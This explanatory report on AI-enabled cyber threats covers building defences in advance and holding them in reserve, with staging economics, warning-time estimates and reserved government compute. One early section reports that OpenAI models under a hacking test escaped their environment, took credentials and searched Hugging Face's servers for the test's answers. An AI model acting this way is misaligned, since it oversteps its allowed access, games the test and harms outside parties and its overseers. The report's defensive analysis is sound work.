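# Preparing defences against AI-enabled threats in advance and holding them in reserve

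## What it means to hold an AI defence in reserve

Holding an AI defence in reserve means building and testing it before a threat arrives in force, then keeping it unused or nearly unused until it is needed. Armed forces have done this with prototype weapons. In AI policy, the same idea covers computing power that a government can claim in an emergency, software trained in advance to spot AI-made attacks, draft licensing rules, and standing arrangements for responding to incidents. Preparing early is attractive because an AI-enabled attack can move faster than a government or company can buy equipment, train a model or pass a law. The drawback is that AI changes quickly, so a defence can go out of date before anyone needs it.

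An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text, images or other data. Training takes **compute**, which means specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power to run them. Running the finished model also takes compute, but far less for any single job. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable models at a given date. Many frontier models are hosted, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the weights instead, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. A common way to alter a model is **fine-tuning**, which is further training on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such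 as recognising fraudulent emails in one language.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a long series of steps on its own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent was OpenAI's. In a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that it had been testing its models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced, and that the models had escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us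 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9 to 13 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face's own alarm system caught the intrusion, leaving the security team with more than 17,000 logged events to analyse. The team turned to hosted frontier models for help, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, because a request full of real attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

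Several defences could have been ready before the attack. The first is a capable model that defenders run themselves, which Hugging Face itself says should be "vetted and ready before an incident". The second is access to a hosted model. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme for cyber defenders only after the attack. The two companies could have signed that agreement earlier, although the attack data would still have had to leave Hugging Face's machines. The third is round-the-clock alerting. Hugging Face improved its alerts only after the intrusion, so that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

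Defenders can also decide in advance who has the authority to act. "An alert can arrive in seconds," the security researcher Florian Roth observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. Defenders can arrange outside help in advance too. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies under AI-enabled attack and found that the response firms he rang were at capacity.

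Other parts of the response had to wait for the attack. Developers cannot fix a flaw before someone finds it, and the OpenAI models had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. A security team can rehearse cancelling many credentials at once, but it must read the logs to learn which ones the intruder has touched. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it did not yet know whose model had attacked it. The substitute model, GLM-5.2, was also new. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, puts its release in mid-June, so a defender who had vetted a model in the spring would have had an older one.

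This is one case, and the account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. The disclosure gives no estimate of the time lost, and the company contained the breach anyway. But it could improvise because it had the hardware and staff who were used to running such models. A hospital or a town council would probably have neither.

### What counts as shelf-ready

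A **shelf-ready countermeasure** is a defence that its owner has developed and tested enough to activate quickly, but has not yet put into full use. **Activation** is the decision to put it into use. At Hugging Face, a shelf-ready countermeasure would have been an open-weight model that the company had already installed on its machines and tested on logs from a simulated break-in, with a named person authorised to start it.

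The company's alarm system differs from a reserved defence because it runs every day, so its operators learn each week from real alarms what it misses. The owner of a reserved defence has to arrange tests to learn this.

A written plan alone also differs from a defence held in reserve. If the plan says only that the team will run an open-weight model in an emergency, the team still has to do the hard work in the week of the attack: finding the hardware, installing the model and learning where it fails. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) seems to be addressing this gap. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, the agency wants organisations to exercise their response plans regularly, name the people who may contain an attack, and make sure they can preserve evidence quickly. Draft legislation is a borderline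 case because the text is most of what has to be prepared. It seems reasonable to count a draft as ready to hold in reserve once lawyers have checked it, officials have tried it on sample cases, and somebody has the power to bring it into force.

A physical stockpile, such as masks or vaccines, consists of finished units that the owner can count and that spoil on a roughly known schedule. A stored model's file will be identical in five years, but the model loses its value as attackers change their methods and better models appear, and the owner has no expiry date to plan around.

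### The prototype on the shelf

The clearest precedent comes from American defence procurement. Earl Wyatt, then the Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities and prototyping, described it in an interview for AFCEA's *Slowing Down Rapid Acquisition*, as the war in Afghanistan was winding down and budgets were tightening. His office had been supplying equipment that troops needed within two years, but would now look three to five years ahead. He suggested that officials might sometimes pay for a prototype alone, "put it on a shelf", and buy the finished system only when "the threat becomes imminent" or something else forces the purchase. This report uses **staging** to mean paying for the early steps of a defence now and leaving the expensive later steps until they are needed. Wyatt also expected that a prototype would show that engineers could clear a technical hurdle, and that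 building it would preserve expertise the department might want later. His deputy, Ben Riley, cautioned that a new technology gives an advantage only for a short time, because the opponent learns to counter it or builds the same thing.

Stopping development at an early prototype is much cheaper than continuing to a near-final system. *Design Skills and Prototyping for Defense Systems* (Warner, 2015), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes prototyping in stages, from a single subsystem, to a demonstrator that settles one hard technical question, to a developmental model, to a near-final system. Each stage costs roughly ten times the one before. A subsystem prototype costs millions of dollars, an experimental aircraft between $10 million and $100 million, and a near-final system about $1 billion. Warner thinks these estimates are low and cares more about how steeply costs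 rise between stages than about the exact figures.

It is much less clear whether prototypes improve the development that follows, and Warner calls the record mixed. In the studies he reviews, the link between prototyping and programme outcomes is weak, and programmes with prototypes overran their budgets and schedules as visibly as those without. The F-117 stealth fighter had a remarkable prototype, Have Blue, yet took about as long to develop as the F-16, a conventional fighter of the same period. The F-117's engineers proved that the aircraft's shape would return little radar signal, then went almost directly to a near-final design. They skipped the stage at which they would have worked on maintenance, and the finished aircraft needed far more of it per flight hour than the F-16, whose designers had completed each stage in order.

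The first plutonium production reactor, at Hanford, is an even better warning. Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago had shown in 1942 that a chain reaction could sustain itself, but the DuPont engineers learned little else from it about a working reactor. The Hanford reactor shut down within hours of starting up because xenon, a by-product of fission, had stopped the reaction. The engineers were able to get it running because they had built in spare capacity.

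These cases are only indirectly relevant to AI reserves. Warner was asking whether prototyping keeps design teams skilled, and his examples went into production, so they give no success rate for prototypes that were shelved. Officials may also order prototypes for the hardest programmes, which would hide a real benefit. Warner's own explanation is that a prototype's scope and timing determine how much it helps. The workshop summary in the National Research Council's *Assessment to Enhance Air Force and Department of Defense Prototyping* (2013) is consistent with this. Many participants valued prototypes as a hedge against unanticipated threats, but one recalled that the F-22 programme had built prototypes for political reasons, without examining the fighter's critical technologies or reducing any risk.

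Hanford and the F-117 suggest how to judge an AI defence held in reserve. Like Fermi's pile, a detector that works on a laboratory's test files mainly shows that the method can work. Its owner still does not know how it will perform with live traffic, tired staff and ten times the expected volume. The economics differ from those of aircraft because copying software costs almost nothing. The large expenses that staging postpones are computing time, fresh data, people and legal authority, and some of these take longer to obtain than money does.

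### Adapting to models that nobody can recall

The argument for building defences outside the AI models themselves has its fullest statement in Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They break the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a dangerous way, the use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Measures aimed at the first two steps, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it, are "capability-modifying". **Adaptation** takes the spread of the capability as given and reduces the damage that follows, in one of three ways:

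- *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or more costly to attempt.
- *Defence* lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds, or limits the initial harm.
- *Remedy* reduces the damage once the initial harm has happened.

The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email tailored to its recipient to get at a company's secrets. Making employees' names and contact details harder to find is avoidance. Training staff to recognise such emails is defence, as is letting very few employees open the most sensitive files. Planting false documents among the real ones is remedy, because if the thief still gets in, the stolen files are less useful to a buyer.

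Bernardi and colleagues accept that limits on models are useful but expect those limits to weaken. The cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training GPT-3 took an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, people who hold the weights can remove safeguards cheaply, and weights can leak or be stolen. Limits on a model also obstruct good uses, as Hugging Face's investigators found.

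Published software can be impossible to take back, as the case of ARTEX showed in the autumn of 2026. ARTEX is a free program that uses AI models to automate the stages of a computer break-in. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that its developer published it in July. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, which relays an FBI alert of 13 November, adds that the developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but that copies and a commercial version kept spreading. By early November, according to the same article, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX contains no model of its own, but published model weights are also files, and people copy them in the same way.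 The models that attackers can use with ARTEX include the GLM family, which also helped Hugging Face.

That overlap is at the centre of a dispute about open-weight models. Nvidia argues that defenders need advanced models they can run and adapt themselves, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answers that where attackers have a strong advantage, open access may well help them more (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions*, 2026). Adaptation does not depend on settling this dispute, because models already published will stay in circulation and defences have to work while they are available.

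There is some reason to think that preparation can work, at least against cyberattacks. CISA, which has responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools like ARTEX, says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these tools add speed and scale but don't change the attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. Defenders can therefore rehearse against techniques they already know. If the tools introduced new techniques, much of the defence held in reserve would be based on guesswork.

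There is less evidence that societies adapt in time. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion to the 2024 paper, uses road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks in part to seatbelts, airbags and enforced speed limits. But the decline came after decades of deaths, and the essay acknowledges that AI spreads faster. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about the merits of the particular measures they list, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for preparing now because threats will remain comparatively limited only for a short time. It made that argument in February 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion and ARTEX, and presumably less of that time remains today.

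Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess the risks, choose responses, then put them in place and measure how well they work. A shelf-ready countermeasure is partway through the last step, since someone has chosen the response and built a working version but has put off deploying it and measuring its effects.

### Four candidates

The four defences in the table differ a good deal in what has to be built and who can activate them. Each entry describes a typical arrangement.

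| Candidate | What is built now | What is left for later | Who would activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved government compute | A right to priority use of chips and power, with vetted open-weight models installed and tested | Running at full scale; extra capacity; staff on shift | The minister or agency head who holds the priority right |
| Pre-trained detection models | A general detector, a test set and the software for fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on samples of the actual threat; connection to live systems | The agency or company that runs the detector |
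| Drafted licensing rules | Legal text, definitions, application forms and trial cases | Enactment, a staffed licensing office and enforcement | The legislature, or a minister with powers it has already granted |
| Standing incident-response arrangements | Contracts, contact lists, agreed authority and regular exercises | Extra responders; the investigation and the repairs | A named incident lead in the government or company |

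Three of the four fit the adaptation framework easily. Detectors serve defence, incident response mostly serves remedy, and reserved compute can support either. Licensing fits less easily because a rule about who may train or release a frontier model acts on development and spread, which Bernardi and colleagues class as modifying capabilities. Such a rule cannot control weights that people have already downloaded. A licence for something an attacker still has to obtain, such as large amounts of rented compute, works as avoidance and still has some effect after the models are released.

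## How to judge whether a defence is worth preparing early

All four candidates cost money before anyone knows whether the threat will come, and sometimes it is better to wait. A planner can decide in three steps: compare the time a defence takes to build with the warning the planner is likely to have, find the parts that cause the delay, and work out how much having those parts early is worth.

### Build time against warning time

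**Build time** is the time it takes to produce a working defence from scratch. **Warning time** is the time between a credible sign of a threat and the harm it does. If warning time is reliably longer than build time, the planner should wait. Engineers who start after the warning can design for the actual threat with newer tools, and nobody pays for storage or upkeep in the meantime.

Build time includes hiring, procurement, legal approval and testing, which can take far longer than the engineering. Officials also need time to notice a warning sign and agree to act on it, which leaves less time to build. When warning times vary, planners should plan around the short ones rather than the average. If a defence takes six months to build and the average warning is eight months, the defence will still be late whenever the warning is shorter than six months.

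Suppose a defence takes twelve months to build from scratch but only two to activate from a tested prototype, and the threat, once it arrives, costs $12.5 million a month until the defence works. These figures, like all the inputs to the calculations below, are illustrative. With four months' warning, defenders who start from scratch are unprotected for eight months and lose $100 million. Defenders with a prototype are ready before the harm begins, so the prototype saves them $100 million. With seven months' warning it saves $62.5 million, and with twelve it saves nothing.

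### The open-weight lag as an estimate of warning

For threats that depend on a model's abilities, the lag between closed and open-weight models is one estimate of warning time. Developers can cut off abusers while only closed models have a dangerous skill, but they lose that control once an open-weight model has it too.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Its researchers combine many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. They counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples, which is a generous standard. When they required the open model to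 have a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. They also think the true gap may be wider, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. An unreleased model gives defenders extra warning only if its developer tells them what it can do.

Estimates of how far open models lag in hacking alone are similar or a little longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's investigators had used, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The simulated networks had no active defenders,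 and the testers did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 now the leading open model. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

The lag also varies by task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a range of 3 to 12 months across capabilities. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated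 company network in one of ten attempts. A planner worried about intrusions into weakly defended networks therefore had less time left than one worried about browser exploits.

Developers' release decisions also affect the lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, although the model was already close to the leading US models on hacking benchmarks.

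Some threats come with much less warning than the lag suggests. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so defenders have only until users update. AI can also advance faster than forecasters expect. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Hugging Face had no warning from the lag because the models that broke in were OpenAI's own, which OpenAI was still testing.

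### The adaptation buffer and its critics

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for using the delay between frontier and widely available models to strengthen defences, rather than trying to deny access indefinitely. She calls this delay an **adaptation buffer**, a period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her argument rests on the falling cost of matching a given level of capability. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very large computing clusters, but to keep one fixed ability out of everyone's hands, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, it has to watch more people and smaller machines every year.

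Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, which moves the end of the buffer later, and better forecasting can move its start earlier. She points to trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons, and thinks such evidence has already started the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Toner argues against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to restrict access to dangerous models by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. The case for restriction is that a single successful attack could kill thousands or millions of people. Toner accepts that danger but disagrees about whether the restrictions could last. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and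 even military confrontation, and was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium.

A more awkward objection to holding a reserve is that the buffer may be too short to use. Toner herself acknowledges that someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or that the operators of power and water systems may be unable to change their practices in time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly treats net risk as depending on how fast and how widely defenders adapt compared with how fast open models improve and reach attackers. If the buffer is that short, the case for preparing early is stronger, as long as the prototype can be activated in the time available.

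Four months seems a sensible starting assumption for threats that spread through open-weight models, but it is too long for attacks that use closed models or newly published fixes.

### Stage only the slow parts

Few defences are slow in every part. Suppose a planner assumes four months' warning and expects officials to need one month to decide. That leaves three months to prepare the defence. A detection service might need nine months for a hardware contract, five months to negotiate access to victims' data, two months to collect and label samples, and two weeks for fine-tuning. The hardware contract and the data agreement both take longer than three months, so the planner should arrange them now.

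Collecting samples is quick enough to leave until the warning comes, but only if the data agreement is already in place. Otherwise the team must first spend five months negotiating the agreement, which brings the total to seven. The planner should therefore time each chain of dependent tasks as well as each task. With the agreement signed early, collection and fine-tuning take about two and a half months, so the team can wait to do both and use fresh samples and the newest suitable model.

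For governments, the slowest parts of a defence to prepare are often people and legal powers. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible, lawful authorities. No estimate of the open-weight lag is nearly that long, so these parts fail the timing test even if the warning turns out to be three times as long as expected.

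### What an early start is worth

A part that fails the timing test may still cost more than it saves. To find out, the planner needs six quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the average number of times a year that the need arises.
- B is the loss that a fresh prototype averts, compared with starting from nothing, after subtracting any extra cost of activating it.
- δ (delta) is the rate at which the prototype loses value.
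- r is the discount rate, which makes a dollar saved later worth less than a dollar today.
- K is the cost of building the prototype.
- h is the yearly cost of holding it.

The **half-life of usefulness** is the time an unmaintained defence takes to lose half its value. δ is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the half-life in years. A five-year half-life gives a δ of about 0.139, and a six-month half-life gives about 1.386.

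Assume that needs arise at random at a constant average rate. The chance that none has arisen by time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that the first one arises in a short interval dt at that time is λe^(−λt)dt. By then the prototype would avert a loss of Be^(−δt), and each dollar of that is worth e^(−rt) today. Multiplying these together and adding up over all future times gives the expected benefit:

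∫₀^∞ λB e^(−(λ+r+δ)t) dt = λB/(λ + r + δ)

The owner pays the holding cost only until the need arises. Its expected present value is the integral of h e^(−(λ+r)t), which is h/(λ + r). Subtracting both costs gives the value of preparing early:

**V = λB/(λ + r + δ) − K − h/(λ + r)**

The formula counts only the first need, on the assumption that the owner then builds the full defence. The result depends on how soon that need arises compared with how quickly decay and discounting reduce the prototype's value. When δ is much larger than λ, the prototype will probably have lost most of its value before anyone uses it.

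This example assumes one need every ten years on average (λ = 0.1), r = 0.05, B = $100 million and no holding cost. If the prototype has a five-year half-life, its expected benefit is 10/0.289, or about $34.6 million, which is the most worth paying for it. With a six-month half-life, the expected benefit is 10/1.536, or about $6.5 million. If the prototype never decayed, the expected benefit would be about $66.7 million.

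A **refresh** is scheduled work that restores a reserved defence to current usefulness. If each refresh restores the full $100 million and the owner does one every τ years, the expected benefit before costs becomes:

λB/(λ + r + δ) × (1 − e^(−(λ+r+δ)τ)) / (1 − e^(−(λ+r)τ))

The numerator of the second fraction includes only the benefit before the next refresh. The denominator adds up the later intervals, each discounted and weighted by the chance that the need has not yet arisen. For the prototype with a six-month half-life, quarterly refreshing raises the gross value from $6.5 million to about $56.4 million.

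The owner also has to pay for the refreshes. After the same weighting, quarterly refreshing costs as much as about 26 refreshes paid for today. It is therefore better than never refreshing only if each refresh costs less than about $1.9 million, the $49.9 million gain divided by 26. The table shows the same prototype on other schedules, before subtracting K.

| Refresh schedule | Gross value | Highest price per refresh that beats never refreshing | Value after paying $1m per refresh |
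|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $6.5m | – | $6.5m |
| Yearly | $36.7m | $4.9m | $30.5m |
| Every six months | $48.3m | $3.3m | $35.5m |
| Quarterly | $56.4m | $1.9m | $30.2m |

If each refresh costs $1 million, refreshing every six months is better than refreshing quarterly, even though $1 million is well under the $1.9 million limit for quarterly refreshes. Quarterly refreshing is better only if each refresh costs less than about $0.6 million. If the prototype costs $10 million to build, it isn't worth building without refreshes, and quarterly refreshes must cost less than about $1.8 million each for the whole scheme to break even.

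### How far the answer depends on the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out refreshes. The figures are the most worth paying to build the prototype.

| Input changed | Five-year half-life | Six-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | $34.6m | $6.5m |
| λ = 0.01 (one need a century) | $5.0m | $0.7m |
| λ = 0.05 | $21.0m | $3.4m |
| λ = 0.2 | $51.5m | $12.2m |
| r = 0.02 | $38.7m | $6.6m |
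| r = 0.10 | $29.5m | $6.3m |
| B = $50m | $17.3m | $3.3m |
| h = $1m a year | $28.0m | Less than nothing |

The discount rate makes little difference, especially for a defence that ages quickly. Even $1 million a year in holding costs has a present value of $6.7 million, which is more than the whole benefit of the prototype with a six-month half-life.

B is probably the input that planners are most likely to exaggerate. It has to allow for the chance that the prototype fails in real use, as Fermi's pile would have if used as a guide to running Hanford. If the prototype has an even chance of working, B is halved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the balance between offensive and defensive AI capabilities as uncertain, so it is hard to estimate how much loss even a working defence would prevent.

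The formula assumes that the need for a defence is independent of the defence's decay, which is sometimes false. A new model may create the need for a detector and also defeat the stored one, so the detector is worth less than the formula gives.

### Acting before the uncertainty resolves

A positive V shows only that building now is better than never building. Building next year could be better still, because the planner may know more by then. Economists study this choice as a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which is a right to buy or sell without an obligation to do so. The standard text is *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Their best-known result favours waiting when an investment is hard to reverse and its returns are uncertain. Spending the money now gives up the chance to learn first, so the expected return has to cover that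 loss as well as the cost.

The same theory supports an early start when a project is divided into stages, because finishing a cheap first stage gives the owner the right to continue. The owner can still stop if the news is bad.

Suppose a planner thinks the rate of need is equally likely to be 0.19 or 0.01 a year, and expects to learn which within a year. The half-life is five years and the other inputs are as before. If the prototype costs $20 million, building now has an expected value of $7.6 million. Waiting a year and building only if the rate is high is worth $11.9 million, allowing for the chance that the need arises during that year. If the prototype costs $5 million, building now is worth $22.6 million and waiting is worth $17.8 million. Building now is the better choice when the prototype costs less than about $13 million. A planner who can split a $20 million prototype into a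 useful $5 million stage and a $15 million remainder may therefore do best to build the small stage now and decide on the rest after learning the rate.

Winter and Bullock apply this kind of reasoning to AI governance. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later by introducing reporting rules, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, improving security for model weights and hiring more expert staff. Their premises are that AI could transform society within ten years and that its capabilities by then are deeply uncertain. Because institutions take years to build, a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late.

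That part of the argument is persuasive, and the timing test supports it. Winter and Bullock's claim about money is weaker. They say governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of helping with such a large transition would justify the cost. This makes B in the formula so large that almost any λ and K give a positive answer. But the same reasoning would justify nearly every proposal, so a planner can't use it to choose between a detector and a computing reserve. It also ignores limits other than money, such as staff. Winter and Bullock describe governments struggling to hire AI experts because private employers can pay many times more. A government that spends freely on weak options will use up staff it needs for better ones.

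They also consider the objection that a government with new regulatory tools will be tempted to use them too soon. They propose oversight by elected bodies, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list because those could be abused. That reduces the risk, but somebody still has to decide when to use the tools, which a reader commenting at AI Frontiers calls the harder problem.

### When nobody can estimate the need

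Nobody knows λ, which is the most obvious objection to the formula. The record of AI-enabled attacks is short, and the rate is almost certainly changing. For a rare catastrophe, there may be no record at all.

A planner can get round part of this problem by working backwards. Setting V to zero, with no holding cost, gives the lowest rate of need at which the prototype pays for itself:

λ* = K(r + δ)/(B − K)

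For a $5 million prototype that averts $100 million in losses, the break-even rate λ* is about 0.01 a year if the prototype has a five-year half-life, which means it must be needed about once a century. With a six-month half-life, λ* is about 0.076, or once every 13 years. If the prototype costs $20 million, the break-even rates are about once every 21 years and once every 2.8 years. The planner then only has to judge whether the true rate is above or below break-even. After the Hugging Face intrusion and ARTEX, many people would accept that a large organisation will need help against an AI-enabled intrusion more often than once a century. Far fewer would agree on whether it will need help every three years, so a planner facing that threshold should look for a cheaper or longer-lasting version of the defence.

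Putting a best guess into the formula also overstates the value when the guess is very uncertain. In the example with two possible rates, the average rate is 0.1, which would give a gross value of $34.6 million. Calculating the value at each rate and then averaging gives $27.6 million, because each further increase in the rate adds less to the benefit. Working backwards shows which decisions depend on these difficulties, though it doesn't remove them.

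### When small options become a large bill

A reserve can become expensive even when each item in it looks cheap. Forty prototypes at $5 million each cost $200 million to build. If each also costs $500,000 a year to hold, then at the rates used above, holding costs add $3.3 million per prototype, for a total of about $333 million. Even if every item passed its own test, the owner will still have to justify spending $20 million a year on things that nobody is using.

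The benefits may not add up in the same way. If two detectors target the same kind of fraud, the second is worth only the losses it prevents that the first would not. The planner should therefore calculate B for each new defence assuming the existing ones are in place. Many prototypes will also need the same few engineers in the same week, so half of a reserve that seems large enough may go unused because nobody is free to activate it.

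A fixed budget helps because planners then have to weigh new proposals against what is already in the reserve. If each defence costs $5 million to build and nothing to hold, the example with a five-year half-life returns about $6.90 per dollar spent, and the one with a six-month half-life returns about $1.30. Both pass the test, but the owner of a crowded reserve should drop the six-month one first. If skilled staff are scarcer than money, the planner should rank the candidates by value per month of staff time instead, which may change the order.

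## Reserved government compute and the models to run on it

A government would use reserved compute against AI-enabled attacks mainly to find and patch software flaws, analyse attacks and retrain detectors. These jobs differ in how much computing they need and whether they can wait for an emergency, so not all of them justify a reserve.

### The work a reserve would do

Finding flaws is probably the largest job, because a model has to read huge amounts of code and test whether each suspected weakness is real. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises organisations to search their software with frontier models and rank what they find. Technical experts, often using the same models, should then write and install the patches. Some patches will work for everyone who uses a program, but others have to be tailored to a single system.

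CSIS wants organisations to harden their systems within a few months and to monitor them constantly afterwards, which is everyday work. A government that left its chips unused until an attack came would waste months when it could have been fixing flaws.

A reserve makes more sense for sudden peaks in demand, such as when a new model can find flaws that earlier models missed and many organisations need to search the same code again at once. An executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. If officials could run a model on their own machines during the review, they could also use it to search the software that hospitals and power companies depend on.

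Analysing one attack takes much less computing. Hugging Face's team analysed one in hours on machines it already had. A national reserve would matter if a hundred hospitals and town councils were under attack in the same week, since few of them could run a large model themselves. Retraining a detector on fresh samples also needs computing only for a short time.

It is hard to say how much damage these measures would prevent. According to CSIS, the strongest results for AI-enabled defence come from controlled or pilot settings, with little use at scale so far.

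### The COVID-19 consortium

The best precedent for sharing computers in an emergency is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which American government agencies, companies and universities formed in March 2020. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for a permanent successor, gives the fullest account. By then the consortium had 43 members from several countries and more than 600 petaflops of combined computing power. A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations a second. The figure doesn't convert directly into a number of AI chips, because their headline ratings are usually for less precise arithmetic.

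Researchers applied for time on the machines, and the consortium matched each approved project to a suitable computer. It reviewed more than 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, including work on the structure of the virus, possible drugs and the delivery of medical supplies. The Council, which reports these figures, doesn't estimate how much sooner any treatment arrived as a result.

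The consortium had a working system within its first week because the machines already existed and the National Science Foundation already had a process for reviewing proposals. Members also felt the urgency and were willing to improvise. Improvising meant heavy extra work for staff, and other research had to wait while the machines were used for pandemic work. The Council thinks that earlier agreements with health and emergency agencies would have increased the consortium's effect on patient care.

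A more serious limitation for AI defence is that members had signed no formal agreements on confidential work, so they supported only publishable research. The Council calls that model inadequate for cybersecurity. A hospital can't publish its logs during an attack, and publishing a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

### The 2021 blueprint

The blueprint was meant to replace improvisation with standing arrangements. A programme office would write criteria for activating and deactivating the reserve, and a separate federal body would approve each activation. The office could also ask that body to respond to an unforeseen crisis that the criteria did not cover. The office would recruit owners of computers, data and software, sign agreements with them in advance, and hold at least one exercise a year. The exercises would test the software and let the people who run the computers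 meet those who would use them.

The Council estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year and that a software platform linking the members' machines would cost another $2 million a year. It also recommended that agencies have 20% more computing capacity than they needed for normal work, at a cost of 20% of their yearly spending on computing. For an agency that spends $500 million a year on computing, the extra capacity would cost $100 million, which is 25 times the combined yearly cost of the office and platform.

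Agencies would use the extra machines for ordinary work between emergencies. In return, they would have to hand over a much larger share of their whole system when the reserve was activated.

The White House received seven responses when it asked for comments on the idea. In one, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that an emergency may disrupt the computers that make up the reserve. This is a particular problem for cyberattacks, because an attacker who breaks into a large cloud company could disable part of the defence along with the target. Hewlett Packard Enterprise also suggested that members should not be able to opt out when their machines match a need, which would make the reserve more dependable but presumably make members harder to recruit.

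### The 2024 exercise and the pilot office

Three years later, the reserve had a pilot office. Working with that office, the federal programme for computing and network research sponsored a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion of how people would respond to an imagined crisis. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes how 20 experts, mostly from government agencies and national laboratories, met in Washington on 21 August 2024. The experts discussed a large leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay, then an eruption of Mount Rainier at two points, one week and six months after it began.

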